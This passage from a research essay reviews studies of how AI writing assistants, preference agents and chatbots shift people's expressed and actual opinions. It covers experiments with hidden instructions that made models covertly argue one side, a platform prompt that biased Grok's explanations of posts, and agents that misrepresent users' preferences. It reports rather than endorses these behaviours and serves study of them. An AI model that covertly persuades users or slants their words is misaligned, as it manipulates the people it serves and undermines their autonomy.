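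Politics may not fully explain the shifts either. Gemma 3 12B, the model the paper examines most closely, moved posts about Hillary Clinton towards supporting her and posts about Donald Trump towards supporting him. Perhaps polishing a post makes it friendlier towards its subject, or perhaps the scoring software counts friendly wording as support. To check that their scores respond to political content, the researchers told the models to adopt various ideologies. As the instructions became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. But no people rated these posts, so readers might not notice the same shifts.

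### Why the studies disagree about strength

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Röttger and colleagues measure how far a person's position is from the middle of a 0 to 100 scale, while Tsirtsis and colleagues measure changes in the position itself, on a 0 to 1 scale. Suppose AI moves every post about feminism 5 points toward support on the 0 to 100 scale. A supporter at 70 moves to 75 and looks more extreme, while an opponent at 30 moves to 35 and looks milder. With equal numbers of each, the average position rises by 5 points and the average extremity stays the same.

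If AI instead moves the supporter to 75 and the opponent to 25, extremity rises by 5 points but the average position doesn't change. Real edits can mix the two patterns, so AI can make people look more extreme on average and also favour one side.

The neutral essays about money need a different explanation. Most likely, the writers often didn't tell the AI what they thought. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, if only as a number. Someone who asks for an essay on whether money leads to happiness may not mention her own answer, and without it a model will tend to set out both sides. "It depends" is also a more natural response to that question than to a proposition such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens". And the people who let AI write most of the essay may have had milder opinions to begin with.

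This can't explain the changes to the essays on self-driving cars, because the model could read the students' positions in them. But those changes look more like a shift towards one side than towards the middle. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes the models' versions as converging on support for the technology, and an opponent's essay will look more neutral if it moves partway towards support.

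Which texts a study counts may also matter. Röttger and colleagues left out AI paragraphs that writers had rejected, and Tsirtsis and colleagues' main analysis left out posts that had switched sides, since few users would publish them. The heavy users' essays were not filtered in this way.

An experiment could settle much of this by asking people the same question and varying only whether the model knows their answer. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that telling an assistant your position prevents a noncommittal draft, but not one that overstates your case.

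### How small shifts spread

A slight change to one person's post is unlikely to matter much to anyone else. Tsirtsis and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the same model edits the posts of many people who read one another. They extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how people in a network influence each other's opinions. Each person $i$ starts with an opinion $x_i(0)$ between 0 and 1 and updates it at every step:

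$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1 - \lambda_i) \sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is person $i$'s stubbornness, the weight she keeps on her starting opinion. She divides the rest of the weight among the people she reads, and $W_{ij}$ is the share that goes to person $j$. The function $f$ describes how the AI changes an opinion between writer and reader. Without AI, $f(x) = x$. The difference between $x_j$ and $f(x_j)$ is an authenticity gap, and person $i$ responds to the edited opinion because it is the only one she sees. The model assumes that writers are not influenced by reading their own AI drafts, although real writers can be.

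To get exact results, the researchers first used a simple version of $f$:

$$f(x) = m x + (1 - m)\,\nu$$

The AI pulls every opinion towards $\nu$, the only opinion it doesn't change, and pulls more strongly when $m$ is smaller. Mathematically, this is like giving everyone in the network an extra neighbour whose opinion is always $\nu$.

Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.45, so people lean slightly against something, and that $\nu = 0.7$ and $m = 0.8$. Editing everyone's post once moves the average expressed opinion by $(1 - 0.8)(0.7 - 0.45) = 0.05$. But readers then move a little towards the edited posts and write new posts from where they now stand, and the AI edits those as well. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the final shift in the average opinion is the one-off shift multiplied by

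$$\frac{1 - \lambda}{\lambda + (1 - \lambda)(1 - m)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the multiplier is about 1.6, so the average rises by 0.08 to 0.53 and the population now leans slightly in favour. The multiplier is about 3.2 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.8 with $\lambda = 0.5$, because people who hold on to their starting opinions dampen the effect.

The researchers then ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, replacing the simple $f$ with one estimated from Gemma's edits to posts about abortion. When 60% of users passed all their posts through the model, the average opinion always moved in the direction of the model's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The effect was strongest when opinion was almost evenly split and the model was biased towards the smaller side.

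Only the network and the edits in the simulations were real. The researchers made up the users' opinions and stubbornness, and assumed that those who used AI used it every time. The simulated readers also never learned to discount polished posts, as real readers may after seeing many of them. The simulations make it plausible that small, consistent edits could add up, but they can't show how much opinion has moved on any real platform.

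### Explaining other people's posts

A platform can also use AI to explain a post to readers after the writer has published it. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature gives readers context from the chatbot Grok. The writer can't check the explanation before readers see it and may not know that anyone has asked for one.

Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using X's published instructions. They asked Grok to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, which produced 1,170 claims, and had another model classify each claim. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. After allowing for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one,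 with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance came mainly from a guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views.) Without that guideline, Grok showed no statistically significant bias towards either side.

The posts all dated from 2016 and concerned a single topic, and the researchers classified which side each claim supported, not whether it was true. Still, this is good evidence that a few words in a hidden instruction can change which writers get a sympathetic explanation. The direction of the change is also notable, because Gemma had moved posts about abortion the opposite way. By editing a sentence in the instruction, a platform could apparently do a lot to favour one side or to stop favouring it.

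### Fewer ways of writing

AI can also make people's texts more alike, which researchers call homogenisation. In Röttger and colleagues' first study, readers' impressions of the writers varied less for the AI versions on 22 of the 29 questions. One reason is that AI made writers who had sounded unsure sound more confident but did little for those who already sounded sure.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In all three, this variation declined after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although the abstracts had already been growing more alike. Changes in the amount of AI-written text also predicted later changes in variation among stories and abstracts, but not among news articles, perhaps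 because editors already imposed a house style.

Other things also changed after 2022, so an experiment is better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish them. This typically reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%. In at least one exception, Llama seems to have made the abstracts more varied when asked to correct their syntax and grammar.

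The researchers also trained software to predict writers' traits, such as age group, politics and personality, from their unedited text. Its predictions were less accurate after AI had rewritten the texts, perhaps partly because it had been trained only on unedited writing. Some writers might welcome the lower accuracy, since an employer who can't guess an applicant's age from a letter can't discriminate on that basis. But the wrong predictions leaned towards older, male, less empathetic and Democratic writers, so a Republican who used AI would tend to come across as a Democrat rather than as someone with unclear politics.

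Sourati and colleagues found that the rewriting largely preserved meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1. These scores depend heavily on a text's subject and vocabulary, so the finding may be compatible with the altered conclusions in the students' essays. Swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" in one sentence would reverse its point but barely lower the score. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that a text kept its subject, but weaker evidence that it kept its conclusion.

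When AI makes people's writing more alike, some people's writing changes more than others', because some already write much as the models do. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o for how to continue each sentence.

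AI suggestions made the Indian and American texts more similar. They shifted Indians' writing towards unassisted American writing more than they shifted Americans' writing towards unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small. Software correctly identified which country a leave request came from 83% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% when they had suggestions. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because the suggestions reduced errors about as much for both groups.

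The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food and Christmas first as a festival. Most of the Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but the suggestions still affected how they described it. One person writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An unassisted description of biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and a date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

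The assisted descriptions lack the details that would have told a reader how a particular person celebrates or cooks. Nothing in them is false, and their writers may have been happy with them. Because different people wrote the two sets of texts, we also can't know what any of the assisted writers would have written alone.

The Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions, and the Americans accepted 19%. But the Indians altered or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for the Americans. Agarwal and colleagues also found that each accepted suggestion sped up the Indians' writing less than the Americans', so the people the model suited least had to do more work to sound like themselves.

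## Choices made on the user's behalf

A writer can delete an AI suggestion she dislikes, but a traveller whose AI system books the wrong hotel may not find out until she arrives.

A preference agent is an AI system set up to answer or choose as a particular person would. Some act for their users, for example by shopping or booking. Others, usually called digital twins, stand in for people in research. Both kinds produce an authenticity gap whenever they choose something the person would not have chosen.

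### Building a preference agent

In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) treat delegation to an AI agent as what economists call a principal–agent problem, where you hand a decision to someone who knows less than you do about what you want and may have their own aims. An AI agent can't observe its user's preferences directly, so it relies on substitutes for them, and its developer's training choices also affect what it picks.

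The easiest substitute is a profile, such as "a 27-year-old married woman who likes volleyball". The developer puts it in the prompt and tells the model to act as that person. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models follow such profiles inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and fall back on stereotypes.

A richer substitute is the person's history, such as past purchases or messages. The developer can include it in the prompt, have the system look up the relevant parts for each question, or train a separate copy of the model on it. The methods may suit different jobs. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which training on one man's messages better captured how he chatted, while looking messages up worked better for his opinions and preferences.

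The third option is to interview the person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI interviewer that talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. They then gave a model each transcript and told it to imitate that person. An interview can record what a purchase history leaves out, such as the fear of flying that makes someone always take the train.

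### Scoring fidelity

The obvious way to score an agent is to ask it and its user the same new questions and count the matches. But people don't always match themselves. When Park and colleagues repeated questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, after two weeks, participants gave the same answer only 79.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often divide the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes:

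$$F = \frac{\text{share of answers the agent gets right}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

A score of $F = 1$ means the agent agrees with the person as often as she agrees with herself two weeks later. The best agents that Park and colleagues built by prompting alone were right 72.8% of the time, which gives $F = 0.728/0.795 \approx 0.92$.

That score is misleadingly high, because always guessing the most common answer in the sample, without knowing anything about the participant, would be right 59.3% of the time and score 0.75. It seems more informative to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency the agent closes, which is $(72.8 - 59.3)/(79.5 - 59.3)$, or about two-thirds.

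Average scores can also hide failures with unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read people's Facebook posts and answer a personality questionnaire as if they were those people. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. An agent that rates everybody as moderately outgoing will have a low average error but be badly wrong about a recluse. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but an average score can hide this kind of failure with any model.

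A correlation across people measures whether the agent can tell one person from another. Suppose two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. An agent that answers 3 for both and an agent that answers 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second agent's answers reflect the difference between the two people.

Another kind of test measures whether people can tell an agent from the person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of his messages. In each round, a friend or colleague chatted with both him and the system, then guessed which was real. They guessed correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily have happened by chance. With so few rounds and only one person imitated, the result doesn't settle whether the system is hard to detect. The conversations, on topics such as rescuing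 a baby elephant from a skyscraper, also tested the system on his manner more than his preferences, so a system that did well in them could still book a hotel he wouldn't want.

### Digital twins and the people they copy

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) is the broadest test of whether agents capture individuals. They used GPT-4.1 to build twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale's range.

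| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the twins hundreds of each person's answers made them better at telling people apart, but barely brought them closer to what each person said. On average, a twin's answers were 0.252 of the scale away from those of the person it was copying, but only 0.175 away from those the same model gave with no information about anyone. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

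The digital twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also erred in consistent directions. For example, they were more trusting than the people they modeled and more accepting of algorithmic hiring.

They also tended to give the correct answer where their humans got it wrong. Whether this is a fault depends on the standard of comparison. An agent that notices a hidden surcharge its user would have missed isn't doing what she would have done, but it is probably doing what she would want with full information.

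Park and colleagues report better results. They first released their work in 2024 and have since rerun it on the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. Agents that knew only people's demographics matched 60.4% of their survey answers, hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Interviews raised this to 69.4%, and interviews plus survey answers to 72.8%. A smaller model that also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

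The newer model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped heavily with the interview, but a two-hour conversation about someone's life still reveals a lot about her views on religion and family. Many of the questions in the 19 studies were of kinds the twins had no information about. If this is right, an agent will be more reliable on subjects its user has already discussed than on new kinds of choices.

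Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games with real payments, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. The results are the most relevant ones for agents that spend people's money. Giving the agents interviews and surveys didn't help them predict participants' choices. Their predictions had an average error of 0.29 with this material and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when participants' own second attempts served as the prediction. An agent can apparently learn a good deal about what someone thinks without learning how she behaves when her money is at stake.

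### Always picking the favourite

An agent can predict each choice as well as possible and still misrepresent the person over time. Suppose a woman picks comedies 60% of the time and dramas 40%, and nothing in her record shows which she will want on a given evening. An agent that always picks comedies will be right most often, on 60% of evenings, compared with 52% for an agent that picks at random in the same 60/40 proportions. A developer who scores agents by their share of correct choices will therefore prefer the first agent. Over ten films, it will show her ten comedies, although she would have chosen about six comedies and four dramas herself.

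Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, looked for this narrowing in two studies. They measured distinctiveness (how unpopular a person's typical choice is with everyone else) and diversity (how varied one person's choices are). One measure of diversity was how evenly the choices spread across categories such as music and sport. The other was how much the choices differed in the personalities of their typical followers (Study 1) or in their descriptions (Study 2).

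Study 1 used records from 1,000 US Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 100 pages they followed, grouped them into 50 pairs, and asked GPT-4o to choose one page from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair.

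The 348 participants in Study 2 each chose 10 to 15 films, 10 to 15 books and 10 to 15 podcasts from catalogues of 150, making 12,097 choices in all. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues, either with no information about the person or with a summary of their past ChatGPT messages. The person's own choices were the baseline.

The table shows the difference between each agent's choices and the baseline, in standard deviations. A minus sign means the agent's choices were more popular or less varied.

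| | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Variety of followers or descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, generic agent | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Study 1, personalised agent | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Study 2, generic agent | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Study 2, personalised agent | +0.74 | −0.02 (no clear difference) | −0.18 |

Generic agents favoured popular options in both studies, and by a very large margin in Study 2. Personalised agents reduced the variety of people's choices on three of the four measures, though the effects were fairly small. They made choices less distinctive in Study 1 but more distinctive in Study 2.

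The baselines may explain part of this reversal. In Study 1, the user already followed both pages in every pair, so picking at random reproduces the mix of famous and obscure pages she follows. Choosing the famous page more often than chance therefore counts as a loss of distinctiveness, even if she would do the same. One pair offered Beyoncé and a page called Grilling Out, and a user who followed both might well have picked Beyoncé if asked.

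Study 2's baseline includes people's liking for popular things. Participants' choices were about one standard deviation less distinctive than a random draw from the catalogue, while the personalised agent's were about a quarter of a standard deviation less distinctive. The agent's choices therefore look distinctive mainly because people chose so many popular items. Matz and colleagues suggest that personalised agents may sometimes support the exploration of less popular options. That could be welcome, but an agent that picks obscure documentaries for someone who wanted hits has still misread her preferences.

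The model, the personal information and the options also differed between the studies, so the baselines may not fully explain the different results. The researchers didn't measure whether people liked what the agents chose, so a shift in popularity or variety doesn't prove that any particular choice was wrong.

In some of Study 2's other setups, agents saw the person's actual choices in the same domain, such as the films they had picked, and had to choose more. Agents that picked all the items at once spread their choices across categories about as widely as the person did. But the spread was 1.58 standard deviations below the person's when agents picked one item at a time and each pick was added to the record they worked from.

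A feedback loop could produce this. If the woman has watched 100 films, 60 of them comedies, and her agent then picks 50 more comedies, her record shows 110 comedies out of 150. That record suggests she chooses comedies 73% of the time, up from 60%, but the increase comes from the agent's own picks.

Knowing someone's past choices also had an advantage. Only agents with this information tended to give varied selections to people with varied tastes and unusual selections to people with unusual tastes, especially when they picked everything at once. The information that best distinguished people from one another could therefore also narrow their choices the most.

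Agents don't always narrow the range of preferences. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) had models predict which designs whole audiences would prefer, using 78 tasks from real product tests with 2,073 participants. The models usually spread their votes more evenly than people, who often had a clear favourite. These were simulated crowds, so the result is weak evidence about one person's agent, but it is a reason to check in each setting whether models narrow or widen the range of preferences.

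### Feeling understood

If an agent's errors are hard to see from a single choice, its user may be a poor judge of how well it represents her. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) examines how people make this judgement. Twenty people in their twenties spent about a month texting a chatbot called Day about anything they liked. In a long interview afterwards, they assessed how well AI could extract their values from the chats, embody those values by answering as them, and explain its conclusions.

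For extraction, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed and how they seemed to feel about each. On average, they rated its accuracy 3.95 out of 5. Some saw connections they hadn't noticed before, while others pointed out that the map covered only what they had happened to mention.

For embodiment, participants rated four answers to each question from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), without knowing how the AI had produced them. On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83. Answers based only on their scores for 19 values on Schwartz's questionnaire averaged 4.62, and answers based on the opposite of their views averaged 2.27. But answers from a persona with random values averaged 3.70, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Some participants said these answers were pleasant and general enough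 to suit anyone, which suggests that part of any such rating reflects how agreeable an answer is rather than how accurate.

The AI filled in the 57-question values questionnaire as if it were each participant and explained its answers. On average, its answers matched theirs exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. When participants compared a chart based on the AI's answers with one based on their own, without knowing which was which, 75% preferred the one based on their own.

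One man had rated the importance of his country's security at 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see his reaction as a sign that a fluent explanation can make people doubt their own position. He may instead have learned something about himself, but a month of casual chat is weak evidence about what someone doesn't value.

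By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's perceptions, and the moderate match on the questionnaire is a good reason to do so.

Letting people correct their agents is one possible solution. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, using choices about household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used it to draft a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test scenarios, and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers clearly differed, Fell updated the description and ran the test again. Participants and agents later answered a new set of scenarios separately.

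Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed, but they had not seen how their agents answered the new scenarios. On those scenarios, some participants agreed with their agent almost completely and others almost never. The agents never chose "neither", although participants sometimes did, and the agents expressed strong views more often. On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the user was against. The users worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents stressed the benefits to the grid.

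Agents did best on questions where most people agreed, which is where knowing the individual matters least. Corrections could also go too far. One participant had opposed cheaper tariffs for poorer households in the interview, so the updated agent opposed them in the new scenarios, but by then the participant was neutral.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw their agents fail and then improve, which gave them reason to trust the result, but the improvement covered only the scenarios they had tested. They may also have liked the agents more because they had helped make them. Sometimes the person came to agree with the agent. One participant supported a tariff rule because it might discourage people from sitting and watching television all day. After the agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits, the participant decided that the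 agent had captured "everything that I would want".

These 12 cases show that someone can feel well represented by an agent that often answers differently from them, and the interviews suggest how this can happen, but the sample is too small to show how common it is. Ten of the 12 were strongly satisfied. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 55% to 95%, and Fell chose the participants for variety from volunteers who had already used AI.

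Fell also had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help, so the study can't establish that taking part caused the trust. Because participants didn't answer the same scenarios twice, some of the disagreement may reflect their changeable views on an unfamiliar subject. Changeable views are less likely to explain why the agents so often erred in the same direction.

### Choosing for a patient who can't

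In all these cases, the user could have made the choice herself. Suppose instead that a woman is unconscious after a stroke and left no instructions, and her doctors need to know whether she would want a feeding tube. Doctors usually ask a relative to choose as she would have, which makes the relative more like a delegate than a trustee. Relatives find this hard, and a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that they predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time.

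Ethicists proposed software that would predict a patient's wishes from those of people with similar demographics, but critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind ignores the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) respond by proposing a model trained on material specific to the patient, such as her writing and earlier treatment decisions. They argue that this model could be more accurate and that its predictions would reflect her values more directly.

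Research on other preference agents gives some reasons for caution. If the patient never wrote about illness, the model might treat her silence as indifference, as the AI did with the man's views on security. It might also serve people with unusual convictions worst, because a typical answer is most likely to be wrong for them. Still, relatives don't predict a patient's wishes very accurately, so a model wouldn't need to be very good to help.

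A deeper objection is that even a correct prediction is not the patient's decision. If she had decided, she would have weighed the options herself, could have changed her mind, and would have been responsible for the result. In Enoch's terms, a correct prediction can give her nonalienation, because the treatment fits her own commitments, but not sovereignty, because she didn't make the final decision.

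The reply is that nobody can give her control over the decision now, and that a relative's guess or a doctor's default isn't her decision either. If the aim is to do what she would have chosen, better evidence of that is useful, whether it comes from her daughter or from a model. She could also have authorised the model in advance, as people appoint someone to decide for them, and then at least the method would have been her choice.

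This seems to justify using the prediction as evidence. It doesn't justify treating the prediction as her consent, or using it to overrule a daughter who knows something that isn't in the model's data. Some patients would also rather have their family decide, even if the family might guess wrong, and an accurate prediction about the feeding tube doesn't address their preference about who decides.

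The reply also depends on the patient being unable to choose. The traveller could have looked at the hotels herself, so her agent's prediction was not the closest available thing to her own decision. Relying on it needs a different justification, such as that she asked the agent to choose and didn't much mind which hotel she got.

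## When the output changes what the user thinks

By the end of Fell's study of household energy, one participant's agent matched their view of a tariff rule, but only because the participant had adopted the agent's view.

People often move towards an AI system's answer, even on small matters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with a biased AI also made people's own judgements more biased.

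Because an output can change what the user thinks, later agreement is weak evidence that the output was faithful to the user. Suppose an assistant gives the same opinion to 100 people, 50 of whom already hold it. If it persuades a third of the others, about 67 people will agree with it afterwards. A researcher who surveys them only then will conclude that the assistant represents 67% of its users, although only 50% held that opinion beforehand. An assistant that persuaded half of the others would score 75%, so a developer who relied on this measure would be selecting for persuasiveness.

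### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to test whether a writing assistant changes its users' opinions on a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. The model had a hidden instruction to explain either why social media is good for society or why it is bad, with half of these people assigned to each version.

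The model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Because they wanted to know what a strongly slanted assistant could do, their results don't show how much an ordinary assistant shifts opinion.

Separate judges labelled every sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences without taking any suggestion and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The assistants influenced the fastest writers most, but they also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

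In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, but the task took only about six minutes.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask people for their opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then feel committed to their answers. Random assignment still let them compare groups, but they couldn't tell which individuals had changed their minds. After the task, they asked people what they had thought before it, and even these answers had shifted by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking users to recall their earlier opinions is therefore a poor substitute for asking beforehand.

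Most writers did not notice the slant. Of those whose views matched the assistant's suggestions, 10% said that the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views conflicted with them. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions balanced, and only about 20% thought that the assistant had influenced their argument.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people, on issues such as standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

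The second experiment fixed the main weakness in the earlier design. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, it used the newer GPT-4 and recorded people's attitudes before they wrote. The comparison group's attitudes did not shift, so the change among people who used the assistant came from the assistant and not from writing about the issue.

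Most people again didn't notice the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to *Sneaky* in Science News Explores. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Röttger and colleagues' pop-up messages and the banners about sycophancy failed similarly.

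It is less clear why co-writing changes minds. The suggestions might persuade writers with arguments they hadn't thought of, but two findings count against this. Jakesch and colleagues found the slant in people's posts from the first sentence, whereas the effect of arguments would probably have built up as people wrote. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that similar material had less influence when people read it as static text.

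Another explanation is that people infer what they think from what they have just written. This can't fully explain the results either, because opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. My best guess is that a suggestion has more influence when it arrives while the writer is still working out what to say. Schiller and colleagues' worry about AI "intercepting" a person's thinking would fit this guess, though neither experiment tested it directly.

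### Eight weeks of covert argument

A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states about four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction allowed the model to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

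Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a payment of \$1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question measure, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

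One reason for the tenfold difference is that covert arguments seldom reached anyone. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This was after the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics about the economy to create more openings. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share gives the effect on those it actually reached:

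$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That still leaves a fivefold difference, which more frequent exposure doesn't seem to explain. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

The covert arguments were also short. In conversations where the covert chatbot raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, while some had seen their last covert argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of seeing an argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour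 determined who was in that group.

The 21 points may not have lasted. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, but in their earlier test on the same platform, the effect of a one-sided chatbot faded within weeks. People in that test discussed social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found with a writing assistant. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

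Users exposed to the covert persuasion were slightly more likely to notice it and slightly less inclined to keep using the chatbot. On five-point scales, they agreed about 0.13 points more than the comparison group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their inclination to keep using it was about 0.14 points lower. But they didn't send detectably fewer messages during the experiment. Velez and colleagues argue that a company faces a dilemma, because a chatbot that argued more often or more forcefully would persuade more people but would also be easier to detect.

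These results don't contradict the writing experiments, in which participants had to write about the issue, saw a slanted suggestion at every pause and answered the survey soon afterwards. The later experiment found a half-point shift, about the same as the 0.49 points from the open conversation and ten times the 0.05 points from the covert arguments, although the issues and questions differed.

Which result matters more depends on the concern. Someone worried about elections needs to know the average effect on everyone who uses a chatbot, and most people hardly ever discuss politics with one. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. But the resident who asks for help with her comment on the forest has raised the subject herself. She is in much the same position as the people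 in the writing experiments, so those results are more relevant to her, even though most users never ask about forests.

### Whose ratings should count

If an AI system can change what its user wants, then telling it to give her what she wants is not a complete instruction. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. They write

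$$R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

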